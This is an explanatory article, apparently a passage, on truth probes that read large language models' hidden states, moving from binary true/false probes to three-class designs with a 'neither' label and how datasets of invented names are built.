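# Probing the beliefs of large language models with more than two labels

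## What a truth probe does, and what two labels leave out

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a large language model's internal activations to predict whether the statement the model is processing is true. Researchers build these probes because the text a model produces doesn't reliably show what it has learned. A model can repeat a common human misconception, or follow a misleading prompt into a wrong answer, and sound just as confident as when it is right. Since the first truth probes appeared in 2022 and 2023, most have sorted statements into two classes, true and false. Neither class fits a statement if the model has learned nothing about whether it is true, so newer work adds a third class, and sometimes more, for such statements.

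### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an update for every token, partly from the tokens before it, and adds that update to the token's vector. The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, two open models from Meta that each have 32 layers and 4096 numbers in each hidden state. In either model, a ten-token sentence produces 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million numbers, and a typical probe uses just one of those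 hidden states.

Most truth probes are linear, which means that they compute a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = h \cdot \theta + \beta$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $\theta$ is a vector of the same length and $\beta$ is a single number, the offset. A positive score means "true" and a negative one "false". For example, with three numbers instead of 4096, if $h = (0.5, -1.2, 0.3)$, $\theta = (2, 1, 0)$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the score is $1.0 - 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.2$, so the probe outputs "true". The vector $\theta$ is the probe's *direction*. Moving a hidden state along $\theta$ changes the score, but moving it at right angles to $\theta$ does not, so statements on quite different subjects can get the same score. Many probes also use a sigmoid function to squeeze the score into the range from 0 to 1, which makes it look like a probability, but it need not behave like one.

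To train a probe, a researcher collects statements with known truth values, runs the model on each statement and stores one hidden state, then fits $\theta$ and $\beta$ so that the scores separate the true statements from the false ones. The model's weights do not change.

The researcher also has to pick a layer and a token. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier averaged 83% accuracy on layer 16 of LLaMA2-7b but 71% on the last layer. A later replication, *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), found the same decline toward the end of the network. Azaria and Mitchell guess that the last layer is mostly used to choose the next token.

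Researchers usually probe the last token of the statement, and Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave an experimental reason for this choice. They had a model judge the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, then reran it, replacing one hidden state at a time with the corresponding one from an otherwise identical prompt about Toronto. Replacing a hidden state at the statement's last word or full stop pushed the model toward answering "TRUE". Replacing one at the city name did too, but those hidden states probably just represent the city. They hypothesize that the hidden states at the end of the statement store its truth value.

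The easy way to test a probe is to hold back part of the data, as Marks and Tegmark did when they trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%. They also tested on entirely different datasets, which is much more informative. A probe trained only on sentences about cities might learn that "Beijing" and "China" go together and so score well on other sentences about cities, even though this association has little to do with truth. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) raises this worry about much of the earlier work, which trained probes on one or a few datasets and evaluated them on the same or similar ones.

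### Truth, encoding and output

Azaria and Mitchell discuss a model that generates the sentence "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of Niger." The sentence is false because Tiztoutine is in Morocco, a fact about the world that anyone can check in a gazetteer.

The town of Tiztoutine is in Morocco. The model may have learned this, it may have learned something wrong, or the name may never have appeared in its training data.

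The model's output is a third matter, and Azaria and Mitchell explain how the model could produce the false sentence in any of these cases. The model writes one token at a time. Many African countries have names that begin with "the republic of", so those words are a plausible continuation. Once the model has written them, Morocco (a kingdom) no longer fits, and the model finishes with "Niger".

A truth probe tries to measure what a model encodes, and there is some direct evidence that this can differ from what the model outputs. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) put a series of wrongly answered questions before their test questions. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, accuracy based on the model's output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of a probe on its hidden states rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The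 misleading prefix had little effect on most of the other models they tested, so this evidence comes from one model.

The probability a model assigns to a text is no substitute for a probe either. Marks and Tegmark point out that after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. Truth and log probability correlate at 0.85 across their plain statements about cities, but at −0.63 across the negated versions.

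### Binary probes from 2022 to 2024

Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, on 6,084 true and false statements about six topics, including cities, chemical elements and animals. They tested it each time on a topic left out of training, and its average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave about 54%, barely above chance. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann soon showed that the classifier fails on sentences containing "not", which suggests that it had learned a feature that only correlates with truth, and only in affirmative sentences.

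Burns and colleagues had taken a different route a few months earlier and used no truth labels at all. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes a yes-no question and forms two texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". It then looks for a direction along which the two get probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimize

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to 1. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything, and Burns and colleagues note that it amounts to the law of excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false. The method averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Logistic regression with labels, which Burns and colleagues treat as a ceiling, reached 83.7%. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing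 of Knowledge* (2024) takes up a later objection, that the most prominent feature to survive this procedure need not be knowledge.

Marks and Tegmark's mean-difference probe is among the simplest possible. Its direction is the average hidden state of the true statements minus that of the false ones. On the larger models they tested, it generalized about as well as logistic regression. They also shifted hidden states along the probe's direction to check whether the model's answers changed, and in most of these interventions it did better than logistic regression. Training on statements together with their negations improved transfer to other negated statements, though why this was necessary remained unclear.

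Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. They approximate the hidden state of a statement on topic $i$ as

$$\mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the topic's average, $\tau$ is +1 for true and −1 for false statements, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a second direction that flips when the sentence contains a "not". Among affirmative statements, true and false then differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$, so a mean-difference probe trained on those alone will point along $t_G + t_P$. Among negated statements they differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$. Scored along the first direction, that difference is proportional to $|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$, which is close to zero if the two vectors have similar lengths. The probe goes blind on negations.

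Their own probe, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), learns $t_G$ and a direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences. It projects each hidden state onto both directions and fits a logistic regression to the two resulting numbers. On unseen topics, TTPD was no more accurate than ordinary logistic regression (93.9% against 94.6%). On 104 replies from role-play scenarios, some of them lies, TTPD reached 93.8% accuracy and ordinary logistic regression reached 79%.

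Two-label probes are still standard. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes a version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and trains it only on examples labeled "correct" or "hallucination". *LUMOS* (2026) uses the same classifier to score the four options of a multiple-choice question and selects the option with the highest score, so it gives an answer even when the model has no information about the question.

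### The statement with no right label

The statement "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" comes from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), the main work on three-class probing, which first appeared in June 2025 and has been accepted at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated both names artificially and checked that no real city or country has them, so a model is very unlikely to have learned anything about either. It should have no support for the statement or for its negation, and they call such statements *neither*. A binary probe will still give the sentence a positive or negative score.

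A weak score, near the boundary, might mean that the model has no idea. Azaria and Mitchell suggested something similar in their limitations section. They wrote that detecting whether a model is sure or unsure may be more useful in practice, and proposed a stricter threshold or a vote among several classifiers.

This has two problems. First, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that a score in the middle is ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain or the probe may be bad at reading that region of the space. Second, unfamiliar statements often don't score in the middle. Training fixes the direction using only true and false statements, so nothing in the procedure controls where other kinds of statements will fall. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show a mean-difference probe that places *neither* statements well inside the ranges for confident "true" or "false" scores. In a case that looks similar,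 Azaria and Mitchell's classifier gave "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" a score of 0.05, close to certain falsehood. The sentence is true ("basketeer" is a rare word for a basketball player), and they suspect that the model did not know the word.

Contrast-Consistent Search is even less suited to representing the third state, because its training objective penalizes it. If the probe assigns probability 0 to both a statement and its negation, the loss is 1. Assigning 0.5 to both gives a loss of 0.25, and a confident 1 and 0 gives a loss of 0, even if the model has no information about the statement.

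Ordinary evaluations hide the problem, since their test sets contain only true and false statements. To measure it, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for uninformative ones. Unlike accuracy, it gives no credit for always guessing the largest class. For any number of classes it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{s\,c - S_{pt}}{\sqrt{(s^2 - S_{pp})(s^2 - S_{tt})}}$$

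where $s$ is the number of statements and $c$ the number the probe gets right. The other three terms are sums over the classes. If $t_k$ statements belong to class $k$ and the probe puts $p_k$ there, $S_{pt}$ adds up the products $p_k t_k$, $S_{pp}$ the squares of the $p_k$ and $S_{tt}$ the squares of the $t_k$.

Suppose a binary probe is right on 90 of 100 true statements and 90 of 100 false ones, and splits 100 *neither* statements evenly:

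| | Probe: true | Probe: false | Probe: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 true statements | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 false statements | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 100 *neither* statements | 50 | 50 | 0 |

On the first two rows alone, $s = 200$, $c = 180$ and every $p_k$ and $t_k$ is 100, so the MCC is $(36{,}000 - 20{,}000)/20{,}000 = 0.80$. With the third row, $s$ rises to 300 and $c$ stays at 180. The probe puts 150 statements in each of its two classes and none in the third. The numerator is $54{,}000 - 30{,}000 = 24{,}000$, the denominator is $\sqrt{45{,}000 \times 60{,}000} \approx 51{,}960$, and the MCC drops to about 0.46. Even a probe that got all 200 statements in the first two classes right would score only about 0.58 if it still split the *neither* class evenly.

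Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad attribute the failure of binary probes to three assumptions, which they reject. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single axis, so evidence against a statement is equally strong evidence for its negation. The second is that world labels, the labels a human reference source would give, are good proxies for what the model knows. The third is that the signal is at the last token of the statement.

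This criticism applies to some of the earlier work more than the rest. Bürger and colleagues had already used two truth directions instead of one, although both serve to tell true from false. Marks and Tegmark deliberately kept to simple statements that their models were very likely to understand. This makes world labels a much safer proxy, but it also means that their training data contained hardly any statements that a model would have no basis for judging.

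## Choosing which belief states to distinguish

A probe with a third label needs a definition of that label. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define all three labels by how strongly a model's knowledge supports a statement $\phi$ and its negation $\neg\phi$. They write $K$ for the knowledge the model acquired in training and choose two thresholds, $\zeta$ and $\xi$, each greater than 0 and at most 1. Then $\phi$ is

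- *true* if $P(\phi \mid K) \ge \zeta$,
- *false* if $P(\neg\phi \mid K) \ge \xi$,
- *neither* if both fall short.

These labels describe the model rather than the world, so a common misconception is labeled *true* if the model has strong support for it. The model's *belief state* for a statement is the attitude that a probe assigns to the model: belief, disbelief, or, for the *neither* class, suspended belief.

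### What the definition allows

Suppose both thresholds are 0.8, and take four statements with made-up numbers for the model's support:

| Statement | Support for it | Support for its negation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | 0.95 | 0.05 | *true* |
| Riga is in Estonia | 0.04 | 0.96 | *false* |
| This fair coin will land heads | 0.50 | 0.50 | *neither* |
| Staakess is in Marbate | 0.01 | 0.01 | *neither* |

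Ordinary probability theory rules out the last row, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to 1. The condition for *neither* then becomes $1 - \xi < P(\phi \mid K) < \zeta$, here between 0.2 and 0.8. So *neither* can only mean a middling credence (degree of belief).

If the probability of the sentence about Staakess then stays at 0.01, its negation gets 0.99 and the label changes to *false*. This is reasonable, because there are roughly 200 countries. A forecaster who has never heard of a city should give about a half-percent probability to its being in any particular one, so "Staakess is not in Marbate" would be a safe bet. The alternative is to assign 0.5 to both the statement and its negation. That keeps the label *neither*, but the numbers are now the same as for the coin, so they don't show whether the model has learned that the odds are even or has learned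 nothing.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad drop the sum-to-1 constraint, which they regard as an unsupported assumption of earlier probes. Without it, $P$ is no longer a probability in the textbook sense and is better read as *support*, which can be missing both for and against a statement. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) instead counts any departure from a sum of 1, beyond some noise, as a failure of rationality. The disagreement is partly about which quantity matters. Someone who has to bet on Staakess needs credences that sum to 1 but may have no evidence behind them, whereas a probe for *neither* is meant to measure that evidence.

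The outputs of a three-class probe usually sum to 1 across all three labels, so the outputs for *true* and *false* don't have to sum to 1 by themselves. For example, a probe can output 0.05 for *true*, 0.05 for *false* and 0.90 for *neither*. These outputs also reflect support only indirectly, since they express how likely each label is to be right. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such outputs as estimates of a model's support, but cautions that calibrating them doesn't establish that they are the model's own credences.

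### Statements that pass both thresholds

The definition also allows thresholds so low that a statement can be both *true* and *false*, as the coin statement is when both thresholds are 0.4. If the two probabilities sum to 1, a statement passes both thresholds whenever $\zeta \le P(\phi \mid K) \le 1 - \xi$, which is possible exactly when $\zeta + \xi \le 1$. Two thresholds of 0.5 or less therefore always allow an overlap, though at 0.5 each it is a single point. Thresholds of 0.51 and 0.51 prevent any overlap, as do 0.9 and 0.2.

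Without the constraint, even high thresholds may not make *true* and *false* mutually exclusive, because a model could have support of 0.9 for both a statement and its negation. Researchers who want to rule out this overlap must either assume that the two supports sum to at most 1 or add a fourth state, *both*.

Models' stated answers sometimes resemble *both*. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested a model named Jev on 480 pairs, each consisting of a question and its negation. Jev answered "yes" to both questions in 31 pairs and "no" to both, which is closer to *neither*, in only one. The sum of its two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.293 for Qwen3.8-27B. These results are evidence about answers rather than hidden states.

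Logicians have had a system with these four values, Belnap–Dunn logic, since the 1970s. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) has a language model judge separately whether a claim can be verified and whether it can be refuted. Each judgment takes one of three values, which makes nine combinations. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) instead merges two of the four values. If a model answers that a text implies both a hypothesis and its negation, the method returns "unknown", just as it does when the model answers that the text implies neither. That is reasonable if the only aim is to avoid a wrong answer, but it discards the information that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

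Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, asked four older GPT models for separate scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity, with no requirement on their sum. Moral dilemmas averaged 0.605 for truth and 0.470 for falsity. Indeterminacy averaged 0.865 both for paradoxes such as "This sentence is false" and for unknown facts such as whether the number of stars is even, so that score alone can't separate the two. The main result, that the three scores summed to more than 1 in 66 of 100 answers, is weak evidence because three numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would do so five times in six (the paper mistakenly gives one half), and because the 100 answers include five repeats for every combination of model and type of statement.

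The three-class probe of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad has no class for *both*, so it has to assign a statement with strong support on each side to one of its three classes.

### The different cases under *neither*

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give three examples of statements that a binary probe can't represent: statements about entities absent from the training data, contested claims and underspecified claims. Fictional claims and claims with evenly balanced evidence also belong on the list, but only some of these five cases correspond to states of the model.

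**Unknown entities.** When a model doesn't know the entity in a statement, *neither* describes the state of the model. One model may have read about the Moroccan town of Tiztoutine and another may not, so the same sentence can need different labels for different models. Invented names like Staakess are a special case because there are no facts about them for any model to learn. A probe trained only on invented names could detect how odd they look instead of the model's ignorance. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their synthetic statements are proxies that need further validation.

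**Fictional claims.** *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) labels "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" as *neither*. The claim is correct within the cartoon, and a model's training data probably includes plenty about it. But the paper's labels are meant to track truth in the real world, which matters most in its medical dataset, where some of the drugs and diseases come from fiction. This *neither* therefore depends on the statement and on the choice of which world the labels refer to. The model's support for the statement may well be high, and by the threshold definition it could count as *true*.

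Dies and colleagues divide the label *neither* into familiar statements, which are fictional, and unfamiliar ones, which are synthetic. Treating the synthetic statements as true generally disturbed the judgments of ordinary true statements more than treating the fictional ones as true did. This suggests the two kinds aren't interchangeable, even though they share a label.

**Contested claims.** Whether a claim is contested depends on what people think and what evidence they have at the time. A model could be in almost any belief state about such a claim. It might have a firm belief because its training data covered only one side of the dispute, or be in a state closer to *both* because the data contained thousands of confident assertions on each side. If a researcher labels all contested claims *neither*, the probe may learn to detect controversy instead of the model's belief state.

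**Underspecified claims.** *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) includes the example "Her boss has two pets", which nobody can judge without knowing who "her" refers to. The problem is in the statement and its context, so more training wouldn't help, but adding a sentence that identifies the boss might. Vague claims are similar. "John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall" lacks a standard for tallness.

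**Evenly balanced evidence.** This is also a state of the model, but it is nearly the opposite of not knowing an entity, because the model has information that supports both sides about equally. It may have read two histories that give different years for the same battle, or it may know that a coin is fair. Of the five cases, this one depends most on the thresholds. If support is 0.55 for true and 0.45 for false, the label is *neither* with thresholds of 0.8 but *true* with thresholds of 0.51. A statement about an unknown entity, with support of 0.01 on each side, is labeled *neither* at any sensible threshold.

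### Answerable and unanswerable questions

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) comes closest to testing whether these cases have anything in common inside a model. Its probe has two classes, answerable and unanswerable. The model gets a passage and a question, and the label depends on whether the passage contains the answer. In one example, the passage mentions that Norman architecture preceded Early Gothic, and the question asks what came after Early Gothic. The question counts as unanswerable even if the model learned the answer elsewhere. This labeling suits a system that should answer only from the documents it receives.

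They compute the mean-difference direction from answerable to unanswerable questions at every layer and at several token positions. They then add each candidate direction to the model's hidden states and keep the one that most increases the probability that the model starts to write "unanswerable".

The direction reached an average F1 score of 83.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 82.4% for Gemma-3-12B-IT on the dataset it was derived from. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that a method detects with the share of its detections that are correct. Logistic regression did slightly better on the same dataset, at 86.5% and 87.8%. But on other datasets, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by an average of 30.2% for logistic regression, compared with 7.4% for the direction.

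Lavi and colleagues then used the same directions on two different sets of questions. The unanswerable questions in SelfAware include subjective and philosophical ones, and ones on which scientists disagree. Those in CREPE rest on a false presupposition. With a new threshold fitted to each set, F1 scores were 71% to 79% on SelfAware and 59% to 62% on CREPE. With the old thresholds, they were 46% to 57% and 36% to 46%. So some kinds of *neither* seem to partly share these directions but fall at different points along them, and questions with false presuppositions hardly separate.

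The overlap may also arise because the direction represents declining to answer, whatever the reason, more than it represents missing information. Lavi and colleagues chose the direction for its effect on the model's output, and adding enough of it made the models decline 95.2% of answerable questions as well as 96.8% of unanswerable ones.

### Probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable

Some designs distinguish categories based on something other than truth. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) study four categories of event, which they illustrate with ways of chilling a drink. Chilling it with ice is probable, with snow is improbable, with fire is impossible because it violates a law of nature, and with yesterday is inconceivable because it involves a basic conceptual error.

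These are properties of the event that a sentence describes, and they don't determine whether the sentence is true. For example, someone may really have chilled a drink with snow. They also capture more than likelihood. *Shades of Zero* (2025), by Hu, Sosa and Ullman, found that people can tell impossible events from inconceivable ones even though they rate the likelihood of both near zero. A probe that outputs a single probability would miss that distinction, just as it misses the difference between a claim about a fair coin and one about an unknown city.

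Lepori and colleagues use pairs of sentences that are identical except for the part that changes the category. For each of the six pairs of categories, they average the differences between hidden states at the final full stop, which gives six directions. To classify a new pair, they check which sentence has the larger projection onto the corresponding direction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat comparing the sentences' probabilities on every pair of categories in the test datasets. The results for smaller models were much less clear.

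This test only requires the probe to rank two sentences. Placing a single sentence involves projecting it onto three of the directions and fitting a logistic regression to the proportions of people who chose each category. The predictions reflect human disagreement fairly well. About 53% of people think that someone could stay awake for five days, and the prediction from Gemma-2-9B's hidden states was 67%. For five years, the figures were 5% and 25%. A regression on sentence probability barely distinguished the two cases, predicting 63% for five days and 60% for five years. A probe like this is useful for finding out what a model has learned about how the world works, but is of little use for checking whether a particular claim is right.

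### The state of a situation

When a model acts in an environment, its beliefs about where things are may matter more than its beliefs about sentences. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b play a game on a 9 × 9 grid, in which it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Their position probe has one class for each cell, and two binary probes predict whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. They multiply the probabilities from the three probes and rescale the results to sum to one over the game's 142 valid states.

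They need this much detail to test whether the model's actions fit its beliefs. From the model's actions, they infer how much it values each state. Then they calculate how much expected value an action loses compared with the best action under the decoded beliefs. This calculation requires a probability for every possible state. In game states absent from the probes' training data, the loss fell from 0.316 before the model reasoned about its move to 0.199 afterward. The decoded beliefs about the grid became less precise after reasoning, so the improvement didn't come from more precise beliefs.

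The position probe picked the right cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterward, compared with about 2.6% for guessing among the 39 walkable cells. It was within one step of the right cell 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterward. The labels are the agent's actual positions, so a wrong reading is hard to interpret. The model may not represent the position correctly, or the probe may have failed to recover a correct representation.

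This design has no *neither* class and may not need one, since the agent is always in exactly one cell and the probe can represent uncertainty by spreading probability across cells. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) likewise uses probes to read out whole distributions, before and after the model receives new evidence. When there are only a few possible answers, each can be its own class.

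### The model's beliefs and a character's beliefs

A model that reads a story may represent what a character believes as well as what is the case. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, built a four-class probe for this. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees this or doesn't. The story comes with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", which gets one label from Noor's perspective and another from that of an all-knowing reader, which Zhu and colleagues treat as the model's own:

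| | Statement: almond milk | Statement: oat milk |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | Noor true, reader true | Noor false, reader false |
| Noor doesn't see it | Noor false, reader true | Noor true, reader false |

The probes read attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens, in Mistral-7B-Instruct. A binary probe could recover the reader's label from many heads. For Noor's label, accuracy was no better than chance on most heads, though it exceeded 80% on a group in the middle layers. A single probe for all four combinations of the two labels also worked on some heads.

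Two binary probes could in principle supply the same four readings, but the joint probe gave Zhu and colleagues a more useful direction for changing the activations. When they added the direction for the combination in which the character believes the statement and the reader doesn't, Mistral's accuracy on questions about characters with false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%. On characters with true beliefs, it fell from 95% to 85%. Adding a direction for the character's belief alone didn't help, with accuracy on false beliefs at 30%.

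*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) repeated the joint design with models that also process video. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' representations of the all-knowing view are fairly stable, while their representations of someone else's belief shift with irrelevant changes to the prompt.

A model's answers can also mix up the two kinds of belief. Belem and colleagues gave ten models sentences in which a speaker finds something "likely" or "doubtful", and asked how probable the speaker thinks it is. Seven of the ten interpreted the expressions much as people do, but the models' estimates depended far more than people's on whether the statement was actually true. If the characters in a probe's training data mostly believed true things, it would be very hard to tell whose belief the probe had found. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They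 Say?* (2026) separates the two by comparing statements that people believed in a past era with statements false for that era. The resulting direction is almost at right angles to the direction for truth.

### How to choose

The choice of belief states should start from how the probe's output will be used. If two classes lead to the same action, there is little reason to separate them. For example, an assistant that can either state a claim or look it up should look up both *false* and *neither* claims, so a probe that separates "true" from "not true" is enough. Dies and colleagues merge the classes in this way when they count how many true statements lose their status as beliefs. Someone who audits a model in order to correct it does need to distinguish *false* from *neither*, because replacing a false belief is a different task from filling a gap in the model's knowledge.

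Each class also needs labels that come from somewhere other than the model's answers or the probe itself. In the grid game, the simulator supplies them. For unknown entities, a researcher can invent names. Contested claims require a survey or a record of expert opinion. Evenly balanced evidence is harder still to label, because the balance depends on training data that outsiders rarely see. Even a label that seems easy to check can be unreliable. Lavi and colleagues went through 100 of their probe's errors and concluded that the label was wrong in 26. If there is no good way to label a class, it's probably better to leave it out of training and just look at where the probe puts a few clear examples. For the same reason, it's worth recording the kind of *neither* for every statement, even if the probe is trained with only the one label.

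The last consideration is which confusions do the most harm, which can also be used to set the thresholds. Suppose the assistant gets a penalty of 9 for stating a claim that isn't *true* and a penalty of 1 for a needless look-up. If the claim is *true* with probability $p$, the expected penalty is $9(1-p)$ for stating it and $p$ for looking it up, so the assistant should state it only if $p > 0.9$.

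The usual scores do not include such costs. For example, two probes might each classify 100 *true*, 100 *false* and 100 *neither* statements. The first labels 20 of the *neither* statements *true*, the second labels 20 of them *false*, and both classify the rest correctly. Both have an MCC of about 0.91. With the costs above, the first probe's errors add up to 180 units, while the second's cost nothing because the assistant looks these statements up anyway.

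## Building statements and labels

A three-class probe needs training examples for each class, and examples of *neither* are the hardest to find because few people outside a developer know what its model was trained on. Most three-class work so far uses datasets that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built. Both Dies and colleagues and *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* reuse them, so a flaw in the statements can affect several sets of results.

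### The three datasets

City Locations pairs cities with countries from GeoNames, an open gazetteer. Medical Indications pairs drugs with the conditions they treat, from the DrugBank database. Word Definitions pairs nouns with synonyms or broader categories, from a 10% sample of the WordsAPI dictionary. Templates turn each pair into a sentence.

| Dataset | *True* | *False* | *Neither* | Total | Example |
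|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | 7,252 | The city of Mâcon is located in France. (*true*) |
| Medical Indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | 6,903 | Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina. (*false*) |
| Word Definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | 8,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. (*neither*) |

For the statements about cities, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad chose 1,400 places with at least 30,000 inhabitants, taking the 700 largest and drawing another 700 at random from the rest. They made false statements by pairing a city with the wrong country.

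The medical statements took more work, since DrugBank describes a drug's uses in free text. They used two programs to find disease names in the first sentence of each description, and kept only the diseases that both programs found. They also dropped any drug or disease whose name never occurs in a large collection of word counts, which removes the most obscure ones. For a false statement, they drew a disease whose name shares no word with the drug's real indications. This check can miss synonyms such as "hypertension" and "high blood pressure", so a statement meant to be false could be true.

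About half the statements in each of the three classes contain "not", so a probe can't tell the classes apart just by detecting the word. Adding "not" to a true statement makes it false, but a *neither* statement stays *neither*.

About 55% of each dataset is for training and 25% for testing. The other 20% is for calibration, which turns a probe's scores into usable measures of confidence. The cities dataset has 3,999 statements for training, 1,855 for testing and 1,398 for calibration. Each pair of names goes into only one of these sets, so a statement and its negation stay together. Otherwise a probe could be trained on "The city of Riga is not located in Estonia" and then get credit for the opposite sentence in the test.

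The rule covers only pairs, though, so a single name can still end up in both training and test data. There are 876 affirmative *neither* statements about cities but only 219 invented city names, so each name appears in four of them on average. For example, Staakess is in Marbate in one statement and in Soldovadago in another. A probe could then recognize Staakess in the test set because the name was in its training data. For invented names, this is easy to fix by splitting the list of names before forming the pairs.

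### Inventing the names

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invent the names for their *neither* statements in four steps:

1. Break real names into *n-grams*, which are overlapping runs of $n$ characters. The 2-grams of "ability" are ab, bi, il, li, it and ty, plus one that marks the start of the word and one that marks the end.
2. Count how often each n-gram follows each other one, and turn the counts into a transition matrix:

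$$T(j \mid i) = \frac{\text{count}(i \to j)}{\sum_x \text{count}(i \to x)}$$

3. Pick a first n-gram and keep drawing the next one from the matrix until the name ends.
4. Remove every name that already exists or comes too close to one that does.

As a small example, take the 2-grams from three cities, Malaga, Manila and Lagos. The 2-gram "la" occurs once in each. In Malaga and Lagos, "ag" follows it, while Manila ends there, so $T(\text{ag} \mid \text{la})$ is 2/3. "ga" and "go" each follow "ag" with probability 1/2. The generator produces "Malagos" if it starts with "ma" (2/3) and then goes from "ma" to "al" (1/2), from "la" to "ag" (2/3) and from "ag" to "go" (1/2). Every other step has only one option, so the probability of "Malagos" is 1/9.

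Malagos, which sounds like a city, is a real district of Davao City in the Philippines, so the fourth step matters. Longer n-grams produce names closer to real ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use 2-grams for countries and 3-grams for everything else, probably because 3-grams from such a short list of countries would mostly reproduce real ones.

The filters remove a large share of the names:

| | Generated | Left after check against databases or word lists | Left after web search |
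|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 500 | 310 | 219 |
| Countries | 250 | 238 | 138 |
| Drugs | 500 | 315 | 243 |
| Diseases | 200 | 181 | 131 |
| Nouns | 4,000 | 3,305 | no search |

For cities, the first filter removes any invented name that matches a name or alternative name in GeoNames. The second searches Google for the word "city" followed by the invented name, and removes the name if the search returns a city whose name differs by only one or two characters. The remaining cities and countries are paired at random after words such as "Republic of" or "Island" are added to a quarter of the country names.

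### What invented names leave open

The invented statements use the same templates as the real ones, and the names in them have typical letter sequences. If a probe separates the invented statements from the *true* and *false* ones, sentence structure is unlikely to be the reason, but the oddness of the names still could be.

The filters make the invented names even easier to tell from real ones. For cities, they remove every invented name within a letter or two of a real one, which leaves the less realistic names. The problem is more serious for drugs. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad keep a real drug only if SciSpaCy, a text-analysis program, recognizes its name as a chemical, and an invented drug only if it does not. This filter makes the two groups differ in how much their names look like drug names. A probe could use that difference to pick out the *neither* statements without any information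 about the model's beliefs.

Another limitation is that both names in a *neither* statement are invented, whereas real ignorance often involves only one unfamiliar name. For example, a model that has never encountered the Moroccan town of Tiztoutine will still have learned a lot about Morocco. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" might detect only that Marbate isn't a country. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that future work use more natural examples, such as facts from after a model's training.

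### Fictional statements and familiarity

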